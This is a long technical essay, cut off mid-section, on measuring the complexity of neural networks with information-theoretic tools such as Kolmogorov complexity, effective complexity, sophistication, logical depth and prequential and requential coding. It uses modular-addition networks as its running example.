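# Measuring the complexity of neural network behaviour and of the mechanism behind it

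## What is compared: a network's behaviour, its mechanism and its origin

A neural network is a computer program made up almost entirely of numbers. It receives an input, such as an image, a sentence or a pair of integers, as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming values by adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The last layer produces a score for every possible answer. At the start, the weights are random and the answers are no better than guesses. Training runs the network on a set of examples, expresses its errors as a single number, the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of steps, the answers are usually good. A programmer writes the layers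 and the training procedure, but the weights are set by training, and a reader can learn very little from them about what the network does or how.

A claim that a network is simple or complex can refer to its behaviour, its mechanism or its origin. Its behaviour is the function it computes from inputs to outputs. Its mechanism is the computation inside the trained network that produces this behaviour. Its origin is everything that went into making it: the architecture (the arrangement of layers and units), the training procedure, the random seed that fixed the starting weights, and the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) list much the same components in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, where they treat training as a message from a sender to a receiver. Both parties have the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) with its settings, and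 the inputs without their labels. Once the receiver also has the labels, it can rerun the training and get the same weights.

Mechanism is the hardest of these to define. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay of January 2026, compares a network to a chip manufactured as a generic grid of logic components, which an engineer later configures into a specific circuit. Every configuration file for the chip has the same length, but the resulting circuits range from trivial to elaborate. In this analogy, a network has three levels of description: the parameters, the effective program they amount to (the mechanism), and the function that program computes (the behaviour). Dead units and duplicated structure can make the effective program far smaller than the list of parameters suggests. The essay takes "program" to mean a composition of simple pieces, each of which works on few inputs, and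 concedes that nobody has yet made this precise for networks whose weights vary continuously.

### Bits and shortest programs

Comparing such different objects requires a common unit, the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits, so identifying one of eight takes three. When some outcomes are more likely than others, a good code gives shorter codewords to the common ones, and an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The average number of bits per outcome is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, and no uniquely decodable code has a shorter average length.

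Entropy describes a source with known probabilities. The corresponding quantity for a single object is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates it with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones but no other pattern. Its entropy is about 0.72 bits per symbol, so roughly 7,200 bits are enough to describe it.

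One difficulty with this definition is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest lengths differ by at most a constant c, which is the same for every string. A program in one language will run in the other if an interpreter precedes it, and c is the length of that interpreter. The constant hardly matters for a very long string, but Grünwald warns that for small samples, arbitrary details of the language can decide which hypothesis comes out as simplest.

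The other difficulty is that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Suppose a program could return the complexity of any string. A second, short program could then go through all strings in order, stop at the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits, and print it. Together, the two programs would describe that string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. So although any compression method gives an upper limit on an object's complexity, no general procedure can rule out a shorter description.

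In practice, researchers therefore restrict the descriptions they allow. The oldest method is the two-part code, which first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with the help of H. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises the total length, L(H) + L(D | H). Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to n points. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors, which the second part must list. A polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through every point, but stating its coefficients takes about as many bits as listing the points. A polynomial of intermediate degree usually gives the shortest total.

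If H assigns probabilities to the data, the second part has a natural length, −log₂ P(D | H). The loss that most classification networks minimise is this code length, apart from averaging and the base of the logarithm. The first part has no such natural length, and the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. Whatever code is chosen, the total length cannot fall below the Kolmogorov complexity of the data by more than a constant, because a two-part message together with a fixed decoding routine is a program that prints the data. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* works with the case where the first part describes a set and the second picks out the data within it.

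### Addition modulo 113

A small task that illustrates these quantities is adding two integers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so that 60 and 60 give 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so the full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes.

The rule behind the table is `(a + b) % 113`. A Python program that applies it to every pair with two loops takes about sixty characters, or 480 bits, which is less than a hundredth of the size of the table. This count excludes the Python interpreter, which is covered by the additive constant. In an ordinary language without a remainder operator, the program would be a line or two longer, which is negligible next to the 86,000-bit gap between the program and the table. But a language could also be designed with a single symbol for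 the whole table, which would shrink the program to almost nothing by moving the complexity into the language, so a figure in bits means little unless we know what the receiver already has.

Counting how often each answer occurs would not reveal the rule, because every answer occurs in the table exactly 113 times. The answers taken alone therefore have the maximum entropy of 6.82 bits each, but the entropy of the answer is zero once a and b are given.

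Now suppose someone replaces 128 of the answers, about one per cent, with random wrong ones. The shortest description of the damaged table is still the rule, but followed by a list of exceptions. The list takes about 1,030 bits to identify the wrong entries and another 870 to give their values. The total is about 2,400 bits, most of which describe noise. Effective complexity, the description length of an object's regularities alone, would count only the rule.

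### Why the number of parameters settles nothing

Small networks can learn this task. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30 per cent of the pairs. The dimensions they give (vectors of length 128, four attention heads of dimension 32, 512 hidden units) imply about 227,000 weights. At 32 bits each, a common precision, the weights take up 7.3 million bits, more than eighty times as much as the table covering every possible input.

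The trained network's loss on the pairs it had not seen was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the second part of the two-part code, the corrections to the network's answers, takes well under one bit for all of those pairs together. Nearly all of the message's length is therefore in the first part, L(H). If L(H) is the length of the raw list of weights, it would be shorter to send the table without the network. But the network also has a short description, which the parameter count does not reveal. Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of cosines at five frequencies accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores, and that the loss fell further when they replaced the scores with this sum.

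The network had 227,000 weights when they were random, when it answered correctly only on the training pairs, and when it answered correctly on nearly all pairs. All networks of one architecture have the same count, so the count cannot be used to distinguish a lookup table from a rule, or either from noise. It does give an upper bound on the length of the network's shortest description, because a list of the weights is one valid description. That bound also depends on how finely the weights are rounded, and Yang and colleagues point out that the choice of precision affects the balance between the two parts of the code.

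### One behaviour, several mechanisms

Two networks could both answer all 12,769 pairs correctly, one by storing the table in its weights and the other by carrying out the addition. They could not be distinguished from outside, and their behaviour has a single Kolmogorov complexity, at most a few hundred bits plus the constant. A description of the first mechanism, however, takes roughly 87,000 bits. A full description of a mechanism also describes the behaviour it produces, so it can be shorter than the behaviour's complexity by at most a constant, but longer by any amount.

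Real training runs produce such pairs in a milder form. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two small transformers on addition modulo 59, one with adjustable attention, the mechanism that controls how much each input position contributes, and one with constant attention. Both networks learned to place the numbers around a circle. The network with adjustable attention adds the two angles, as on a clock, which requires multiplication. The network with constant attention finds the midpoint between the two positions and determines which slice of the circle it falls in, which can be done with absolute values instead. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the clock method gives a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the frequency. The pizza method multiplies that score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so its scores also depend on how far apart a and b are. The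 two networks agree on nearly every pair if behaviour means the highest-scoring answer, but differ if it means the complete list of scores, so any comparison has to specify first which is meant.

It is also debatable how different the two mechanisms are. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both carry out the same abstract procedure. Each unit responds to a group of numbers that lie close together when one steps around the circle at a certain stride, and the network finds the answer where the groups for several strides overlap. On this account, the clock and the pizza are like two implementations of the same search algorithm, one using a linked list and the other a queue. The two findings are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. A coarser description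 is shorter because it leaves things out, so a figure for the complexity of a mechanism has to come with the level of detail used.

A network's mechanism matters separately from the function it computes because training adjusts the mechanism, and two implementations of the same function can change in different ways. This is so even though a network with its weights is already a program, and its performance on new inputs depends only on the function. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained on addition modulo 31 with the same data, starting weights, optimiser and cosine-based method. The only difference was that in one condition the training signal was rescaled so that every unit in the first hidden layer received equally strong corrections. Without the rescaling, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of 154 of the layer's 256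 units; with it, 254 took part. Accuracy on unseen pairs was similar but not identical, at 99.8 per cent without the rescaling and 97.6 per cent with it. When the networks were then trained on subtraction, the concentrated ones needed 640 passes through the data to learn it and the spread-out ones needed 1,540.

The same experiments show how much a network's origin affects its mechanism. In a wider version of the layer, with 2,048 units, both kinds of network reached 99.8 per cent accuracy. Sager and colleagues then removed the units with the smallest outgoing weights for as long as accuracy held up. On average, 143 units remained in the ordinary network and 1,692 in the rescaled one. Using the number of remaining units to measure the complexity of modular addition would therefore give answers that differ more than tenfold because of the training rule.

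One can therefore ask how complex a trained network's behaviour is relative to its mechanism, and how much of each came from the designer, the architecture or the data. Kolmogorov complexity alone does not answer the second question. An exactly repeatable training run is an ordinary program, so the 7.3 million bits of weights in the modulo-113 network are no more complex, up to a constant, than the training code, the random seed and the one-line rule that generated the examples. By that measure, almost all of the network's complexity was present before training. But the examples contained only sums and their answers and, as *Deep learning as program synthesis* points out, nothing about how to compute them. Nobody specified that the network should use a circle or cosines. Whether a method that appears in this way counts as emergent depends on which of several disputed definitions one uses.

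## Theory: separating structure from randomness

Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of how much there is to understand in an object, because random strings score highest. A record of a thousand coin tosses scores higher than almost any proof or trained network of the same length in bits. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, 2014) point out that the entropies used in physics and communication theory have the same problem. They want a measure that is low for simple objects and for random ones, and high only for objects that are neither.

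The defect matters for neural networks because training data often contain errors, and a large network can memorise them. For example, three networks might each receive ten yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of inputs, so 1,024 bits record the complete behaviour of each network. The constant network always answers no. The random-label network has memorised 1,024 coin tosses. The noisy-rule network has learned a short rule, "answer yes if an odd number of inputs 2, 5 and 9 are yes", from a table with a random tenth of its labels flipped. It also reproduces the flipped labels.

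The constant network's behaviour takes about ten bits to describe, most of them for the number of answers. The random labels take about 1,024 bits. For the noisy rule, most of the bits record which labels flipped. A label that flips with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which makes 480 bits for the whole table. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, describe a two-part code for tosses of a biased coin that gives nearly the same figure for a single string. The first part encodes the number of flipped labels, here 102, in about ten bits. The second encodes the pattern's position in an ordered list of all patterns with 102 flips, in about 474 bits. By a counting argument in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, at most one in 1,024 of these patterns has a description more than ten bits shorter than its position in the list.

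### Effective complexity and total information

*Information measures, effective complexity, and total information* (Gell-Mann and Lloyd, 1996) defines a measure of a string's structure that leaves out its randomness. The paper treats the string as one draw from an ensemble, a collection of possible strings with a probability for each. An ensemble E has a description length K(E), the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, and an entropy H(E), which measures how uncertain a draw from it is. Its total information is Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E). Gell-Mann and Lloyd choose the ensemble with the least total information or, if several are nearly tied, the one among them with the smallest K(E). The string's effective complexity is the K(E) of the chosen ensemble.

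Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turned this recipe into an exact definition:

EC(x) = min { K(E) : E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1+δ)) and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ }

The first condition requires x to be typical of the ensemble, meaning that its probability is not much below the usual one. Without this condition, an ensemble that gives nearly all its probability to the string of zeros would "explain" every string with almost no total information. The second condition keeps the total information within Δ bits of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, K(x). Ay and colleagues prove that the total information can't be much lower than K(x) if x is typical, and that for the ensemble containing only x it always equals K(x), up to a constant.

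For the noisy-rule network, suppose describing the rule, the flip rate and the number of outputs takes 40 bits in a suitable language. The ensemble of all 1,024-bit strings has a total information of 10 + 1,024 = 1,034 bits, far more than the next two. The ensemble "this rule, with each label flipped with probability 0.1" has a total of 40 + 480 = 520 bits. The ensemble that contains only the actual string also has a total of 520 bits, all of it in K(E). These last two tie, and the definition selects the one with the shorter description, so the effective complexity is 40 bits.

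| Network | Best ensemble | Effective complexity | Entropy | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | the string of 1,024 noes | about 10 bits | 0 bits | about 10 bits |
| Random labels | all strings of 1,024 bits | about 10 bits | 1,024 bits | about 1,034 bits |
| Noisy rule | the rule with a tenth of labels flipped | about 40 bits | 480 bits | about 520 bits |

The constant network and the random-label network score as equally simple, although the random-label network's behaviour takes a hundred times as many bits to describe. These figures apply only to behaviour, and the random-label network must still store about 1,024 bits in its weights to reproduce the coin tosses.

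### Sophistication

Kolmogorov had suggested much the same split in talks in the early 1970s, using sets of strings where Gell-Mann and Lloyd use probabilities. Moshe Koppel developed it in the 1980s under the name sophistication, which he explained as the least planning that must have gone into a string. In the form that Aaronson and colleagues give, the sophistication of x is

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

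Here S is a finite set of strings, |S| is the number of its members, and c is a small allowance. Describing the set takes K(S) bits, and picking x out of it takes log₂|S| bits. If the total is about as long as the shortest program for x, the set captures all the structure in x, and *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) calls it sufficient. The sophistication of x is the description length of the simplest sufficient set. Ay and colleagues show that replacing ensembles with sets adds only a small number of bits, so sophistication and effective complexity are closely related.

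Koppel's own version uses a program P and an input D, and counts only the length of P. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) notes that he required P to halt on every input. Similarly, in the set version, the program listing S must stop when the list is complete. Aaronson and colleagues explain that this requirement is essential because, without it, S could always be the set of all strings no more complex than x. A program can list these by running all short programs in parallel, though it cannot determine when it has found the last one. Such a program takes only about log₂ n bits for a string of length n, so every string would count as simple.

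Sophistication can depend heavily on the allowance c. For some strings, a slightly larger c makes it fall from almost n to a constant. Aaronson and colleagues mention a remedy called coarse sophistication, which adds the allowance to the score and takes the minimum of c + soph_c(x) over all c. *Meaningful Information* recommends plotting the length of the best two-part code against the number of bits allowed for the model. For the noisy-rule network, this curve starts near 1,034 bits and drops to 520 once the model is allowed the 40 bits needed to state the rule. Allowing more bits after that doesn't shorten the code, because they only move flips from the second part of the message into the first.

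### Logical depth

Charles Bennett proposed in the 1970s to measure the work it takes to produce an object from a short description. By this standard, a string of zeros is trivial, and so is a random string, because the best program for it just prints it. Bennett gives the digits of π as an example of an object that contains evidence of a non-trivial history.

Bennett defined the logical depth of x at significance level z as the shortest running time of any program that prints x and is at most z bits longer than the shortest one. He allowed the extra z bits because the running time of the shortest program alone is unstable. The shortest program may run for centuries while a program three bits longer prints the same string at once, and a tiny change to the string can reverse which of them is shorter.

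Semenov and colleagues recount a 1979 example from Leonard Adleman. The number 2¹³⁶ + 1 has a short description and is easy to compute, while a random number of that size has no short description. The phrase "the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1" is also a short description of a number, but finding that number's digits requires factoring 2¹³⁶ + 1. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore low for both 2¹³⁶ + 1 and this prime, although the prime takes much more work to compute.

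Trained weights seem deep because a short script produces them only after a long run, but another program of nearly the same length might print them sooner, and no general method can rule that out. Aaronson and colleagues raise a different objection to using running time as a measure of complexity: a short, fast program can generate patterns that most people would call complex. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule.

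### Random strings are simple, complex strings are deep

Ay and colleagues proved that effective complexity, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, is low for strings that no program can compress appreciably. For such a string of n bits, it is at most log₂ n plus a much smaller term, provided that Δ is not too small. Most strings are of this kind, but another of their theorems shows that effectively complex strings exist at every length, with an effective complexity close to n when δ is small. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes strings whose simplest sufficient set contains essentially the string alone, so no part of them can be treated as noise. According to Aaronson and colleagues, the only known way to produce a highly sophisticated string is an exotic diagonal construction, which defines the string by its failure to fit any simple set.

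The main theorem connects a string's effective complexity with its logical depth through a threshold, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the length of the string's shortest program. For 1,024 outputs, the threshold is about ten bits, plus constants. If the effective complexity is above the threshold, and the string meets a technical condition that most strings satisfy, the logical depth exceeds any increasing function that a short program can compute, including a tower of exponents as high as the shortest program is long. Below the threshold, the depth can be as small as the time it takes to print the string.

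The proof also shows that a long rule can count as noise under this measure. Suppose the shortest description of a network's output table is an error-free rule of a million bits, which a computer can expand into the table within a billion steps. The table's effective complexity is then only a few dozen bits plus a constant, rather than the million bits one would expect. Consider the ensemble of all strings that some program of at most a million bits prints within a billion steps, each with equal probability. Describing this ensemble takes only the two limits and a fixed search routine. Its entropy is at most about a million bits, so the total information hardly exceeds K(x), and the table is a typical member. The million-bit rule counts as random under the definition because it serves only as an index into the list of strings.

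So the unrestricted measure gives a low value to everything that a computer can produce in reasonable time from a near-shortest description. The noisy rule can still have a value of 40 bits only because 40 bits is no larger than the constants that the theorem ignores. For a longer rule, one would have to restrict the permitted ensembles, for example to simple formulas with a flip rate.

### A limit on proof

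Even where high sophistication exists, nobody can prove it for a particular string beyond a certain level. This follows from Gregory Chaitin's theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, whose proof resembles the argument that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Given axioms that prove only true statements, a program can search through their proofs and print the first string proved to have a complexity above L. The program's length is a constant A, which covers the axioms, plus about log₂ L bits. If L is much larger than A, the program is shorter than L bits, so the string it prints cannot have a complexity above L. The axioms therefore cannot prove a complexity far above A for any particular string, although nearly all long strings have a complexity that high.

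The same limit applies to sophistication. Aaronson and colleagues note that soph_c(x) is at most K(x) plus a constant, because the set containing only x is always available as a model. A proof that a string's sophistication exceeds L would therefore prove that its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds L minus a constant.

Sophistication is harder to estimate than Kolmogorov complexity for another reason. Any compressor gives an upper bound on K(x), but the condition that defines sophistication depends on K(x), so an estimate of K(x) that is too high admits sets that are too crude. For example, an analyst who counted how often each answer appears in the table of sums modulo 113, but missed the rule, would take the table for a typical string with equal counts and report almost no structure.

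### The observer's choice

The philosopher James McAllister objected in 2003 that effective complexity depends on a subjective decision about which information to discount as random. In the noisy-rule network, someone studying the rule will discount the flips, but someone studying labelling errors will want to model them, particularly if they came from a tired annotator rather than a random number generator. The model takes 10 bits if everything counts as noise and 520 if nothing does. Jain and Wadia (2019), in *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann*, accept that effective complexity depends on the "eye of the beholder" as long as the ensemble is a free choice.

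One answer is to make the choice openly, as Ay and colleagues do by letting the user restrict the ensembles in advance and include the restriction in the notation. In their example, a scientist wants a theory of the universe in which the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, has to be close to 1/137. A colleague who regards that value as an accident permits more ensembles and will usually find a lower effective complexity. Dehghani (2025), in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, requires such a choice before regularity can be separated from randomness. The choice is a coarse-graining, a map π that assigns each detailed state to a broader one. The regularities of x are then the set of all states that π assigns to the same broader state as x, and their complexity is the description length of that set.

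The other answer is to let the data decide. Gell-Mann and Lloyd argued that minimising total information first and effective complexity second gives a result "in many respects independent of the observer". Sophistication lets the data decide in a similar way, by using the simplest sufficient set. But someone must still choose the reference language and the allowance Δ, and Ay and colleagues observe that every string becomes effectively simple once Δ is large enough. The million-bit rule is a more serious problem. If the data alone determine the split and computation time is ignored, nearly all the structure that a network could have is classed as noise. A weaker form of McAllister's objection therefore holds for trained networks. A useful figure depends on which models are permitted, but people who state their choice can compare results.

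### Why unlimited computation hides emergence

Suppose that complexity emerges in training if the trained network contains more of it than the things it was made from. Kolmogorov complexity can never show such a gain. Let o be the origin, with the training code, the random seed and the data in one string. Let m be a full description of the trained network, and b its behaviour, written out as a table over a finite set of inputs. Since running the network turns m into b, and repeating the training turns o into m,

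K(b) ≤ K(m) + c₁ ≤ K(o) + c₁ + c₂

The constants are the lengths of the fixed programs that carry out these two steps, and they do not depend on the network. The second step assumes that the training run can be repeated exactly. If the hardware adds numbers in a varying order, o must include a record of those variations. If this condition is met, the upper limit on K(m) is the same after a million training steps as after none.

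Effective complexity has the same ceiling, since it cannot exceed K(m) + Δ. Aaronson and colleagues give an argument that training almost certainly cannot turn the random bits of the seed into structure, which would raise the effective complexity while K stayed within its limit. Let P be a short program that uses random numbers, and let x be its output. As a model for x, take the set of all outputs that P produces with about the same probability as x. Describing this set takes the length of P plus a number of bits proportional to log n, and x is almost certainly a typical member. A script that draws its starting weights at random and generates its examples from a simple rule is such a program. By this measure, the trained weights of a network that adds modulo 113 are almost certainly no more sophisticated than the script, apart from the logarithmic term. If the data are human text, the structure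 in the text counts as part of P, so the limit is higher.

Both arguments let the receiver of the description repeat the training, however much computation that takes. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Semenov and colleagues show that for any computable time limit, some strings of n bits have Kᵗ(x) ≥ n although K(x) is only of the order of log n. One example is the first n-bit string that no program shorter than n bits can print within the limit. A program can find this string from n alone by trying all those shorter programs, but this takes longer than the limit allows. If t is too short to repeat the training, the program that does so is excluded, and Kᵗ(m) may be much larger than Kᵗ(o). The gain in complexity then exists relative to an observer with limited computation. Epiplexity is a measure developed for such observers. Gell-Mann and Lloyd's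 1996 recipe already included constraints on computation time, but the formula of Ay and colleagues leaves them out.

A time limit also has disadvantages. Semenov and colleagues point out that the value of Kᵗ depends on the type of computer, because a different machine may need a different number of steps. Attempts to prove theorems about Kᵗ soon run into the unsolved question of whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

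### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues tested a practical alternative on a simulation of cream mixing into coffee. The cup is an n × n grid of cells, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each step swaps a cream particle with a neighbouring coffee particle. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number can share a cell. Both versions are short programs that use random numbers, so the sophistication of their states almost certainly stays low throughout. Yet a viewer sees two layers, then a tangle of tendrils, then a uniform brown.

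To capture this impression, they measured what they call apparent complexity, the description length of a blurred picture. They replaced each cell by the average of the square around it, sorted the averages into three classes (mostly coffee, mixed, mostly cream) and compressed the result with gzip, a file-compression program. They estimated entropy by the compressed size of the unblurred grid. Entropy rose in both versions, while complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the side of the grid, n, and the time to reach it grew in proportion to n².

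For the non-interacting version, the rise was an artefact of the sorting into classes. Each particle moves independently of the others, so the expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time. Aaronson and colleagues proved that, with large enough squares and a small correction to the shades, the blurred picture has a complexity of at most log₂ n + log₂ t plus a constant, where t is the number of steps. For a grid of side 100 after 10,000 steps, that is about 20 bits plus the constant. The gzip measurements rose because, wherever a smooth gradient crossed the border between two classes, tiny fluctuations put neighbouring cells in different classes, and gzip had to encode the resulting speckle.

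They repeated the measurement with seven classes and moved a cell to the most common class in its row if it was only one class away. This flattened the curve for the non-interacting version, but the interacting version still showed a rise and a fall. The correction relies on a known feature of the system, that the cream starts in horizontal layers. Because gzip gives only upper limits, the result for the interacting version is evidence of complexity but doesn't prove it. Two attempts to measure both parts of a two-part code had already failed. A codebook method gave noisy values without a trend, and a code that listed the differences between the blurred and the original grid produced artefacts of its own.

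Aaronson and colleagues defend the blurring by arguing that particles affect only their neighbours, so averaging over nearby cells follows the physics of the cup. But in a neural network, reordering the hidden units of a layer, together with their connections, changes which weights are next to each other in the file without changing the function. Blurring that file would give a number that depends on an arbitrary order, so a coarse-graining for networks has to be based on what the units do.

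## Theory: the description length of a trained network

Most of the 7.3 million bits in the weights of the modulo-113 network make no difference, because many nearby settings of the weights give almost the same answers. A sender who doesn't mind which of these settings the receiver gets can use a shorter message.

### Noisy weights and flat minima

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied this idea in 1993. They added random noise to every weight during training and let the training adjust the amount of noise. The cost of a noisy weight is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions Q and P,

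KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)),

with an integral in place of the sum if x is continuous. This is the average number of extra bits per sample when samples come from Q but the code was designed for P. Here, Q is the noisy weight and P is a distribution that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. If P is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight near zero costs about 5.9 bits when its noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and about 2.6 bits when the noise is ten times larger. More noise makes the weights cheaper to send but causes more errors, which the second part of the message has to correct.

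In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made a related argument about minima, the weight settings where the loss is lower than anywhere nearby. Around a flat minimum the loss rises slowly, so a sender can save bits by rounding the weights coarsely. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues object that the classical theory behind such calculations assumes that different weights always give different functions and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks meet neither condition, because reordering the hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and so does changing the outgoing weights of a unit whose output is always zero.

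### The prequential code and the area under the loss curve

Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier compared several codes on image classifiers in 2018. Codes based on noisy weights compressed poorly, while a code that never transmits the weights did much better. This was the prequential code, which sends the training data batch by batch. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained model P₀ and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first batch, X₀, with the probabilities that P₀ gives, which takes log₂ 1/P₀(X₀) bits. The receiver decodes the batch, both parties train on it, and both now have the same model P₁, which they use for the next batch. After T batches the receiver has the data and the trained model P_T. The message has a length of

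L_preq = Σ log₂ 1/P_t(X_t), summed over t = 0, …, T − 1.

Each term is the loss on a batch just before the model trains on it, so the total is the area under the training loss curve.

This is a valid code for the trained model, but much of its length may be unrelated to the model. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) splits its expected length into the entropy of the data, which remains even if the predictions are perfect, and the sum of the divergences KL(P\*‖P_t) between the true distribution P\* and the model at each step. Suppose the loss on a text starts at 4 bits per token (a word or a piece of one) and falls towards 2 bits, with the excess over 2 bits shrinking by a factor of e every 50,000 tokens. The code is 2.1 million bits long after one million tokens and 4.1 million bits long after two million, although the model has hardly changed in between.

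The usual remedy is to subtract the cost of the same data under the finished model:

L_est = Σ [log₂ 1/P_t(X_t) − log₂ 1/P_T(X_t)].

If the finished model's loss on the earlier batches is close to its loss at the end of training, L_est is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. In the example, this area is 100,000 bits after both one million and two million tokens. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a quick estimate of epiplexity, the length of the best model that an observer with limited computation can use.

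The reason for the subtraction is that the Kolmogorov complexity of the model and data together is roughly K(P_T) + K(X | P_T), so removing the second term leaves the complexity of the model. But the two code lengths are only upper bounds on the corresponding complexities, and their difference need not bound the model's complexity from above or below. L_est is also not the length of a message that a receiver could decode, because decoding the data with P_T requires P_T, which the receiver can only get from the data.

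The estimate L_est can be too low or too high. Suppose the training labels are coin tosses, and a learner keeps predicting fifty-fifty on the training inputs but uses the tosses to set its answers on other inputs. Its loss never changes, so L_est is zero, although its behaviour takes as many bits to describe as there were tosses. L_est is too high when a learner is slow to find a simple rule. If it guesses on its first 1,000 sums modulo 113 and gets every later sum right, L_est is 6,820 bits, although the rule takes only about 480 bits to describe.

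### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues replace the subtraction with a code that a receiver could actually decode. It describes a model, the student, that trains on samples of its own output. A stronger model, the teacher, determines which of these samples the student trains on, and the message records only these choices. Sender and receiver first agree on the student's starting weights, the training rule, a random seed, the batch size and the number of steps. Step t then goes as follows:

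1. The seed and the step number determine a numbered sequence of candidate batches, each a random draw from the current student P_t. Both parties can generate this sequence.
2. The sender, who also has the teacher Q_t, picks one candidate, using a rule that gives the chosen batch the same distribution as a random draw from Q_t.
3. The sender transmits the number of that candidate.
4. The receiver regenerates the candidate from its number, and both parties train the student on it to get P_{t+1}.

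The receiver never needs the teacher.

To see why this saves bits, suppose the data are coin tosses, and the student gives heads a probability of 1/2 while the teacher gives it 3/4. A simple rule for step 2 goes through the student's tosses in order, accepting every head and accepting each tail with probability 1/3. Three quarters of the accepted tosses are then heads, which matches the teacher. Sending 1,000 particular tosses from the teacher with the student's code would take 1,000 bits. The divergence between teacher and student is only 0.189 bits per toss, or 189 bits in all, and more efficient rules than this one come close to that figure. As with noisy weights, the saving arises because any sample from the right distribution will do.

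For the whole run, Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected length is at most

Σ [KL(Q_t‖P_t) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q_t‖P_t)) + κ], with κ < 5.21.

The last two terms are the overhead of writing down a candidate's number when the receiver can't know in advance how large it will be. For 1,000 coin tosses sent in one batch, the limit is 209 bits. For tosses sent one at a time, the limit is 5.9 bits each, which is more than the toss itself takes. Language models commonly train on batches of a million tokens or more, where the overhead is negligible and the length is practically the sum of the divergences. This sum doesn't include the entropy of the data or the number of weights. It is roughly the area between the loss curves of student and teacher, whereas the prequential estimate is the area between one loss curve and its final level.

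Actually transmitting the message would usually be infeasible, because the sender must search about 2^KL candidates per batch, or 2¹⁸⁹ for the coin tosses. Smaller blocks make the search feasible but lengthen the message. To calculate only the length, Qiu and colleagues skip the search. They draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives it the right distribution, and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training.

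The code's length depends on the teacher, which has to be better than the student, but only slightly, because any divergence between them lengthens the code. The teacher that Qiu and colleagues use has the same architecture as the student and trains on real data. They average its weights over recent steps to remove fluctuations that the student would otherwise have to follow. They also periodically replace the teacher with a copy of the student, which they train on real data until its loss matches the old teacher's. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was. A better sequence of teachers might shorten the code, so its length remains an upper bound.

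The code is exact only for the student. The student approximates a network trained on real data in the ordinary way, much as a network with rounded weights would. The code length also never decreases during training, so anything the network learns early and later forgets stays in the total. Qiu and colleagues leave open how to remove it.

### The volume of good weights

Urdshals and colleagues return to the weights, but they ask how large a region of weight space gives nearly the same result. Their starting point is a two-part code for n examples from a true distribution q, in which the first part states a distribution p that the architecture can represent. The redundancy is the amount by which this message exceeds the message of a sender and receiver who already know q:

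R_n = L(p) + Σ log₂ (q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ)).

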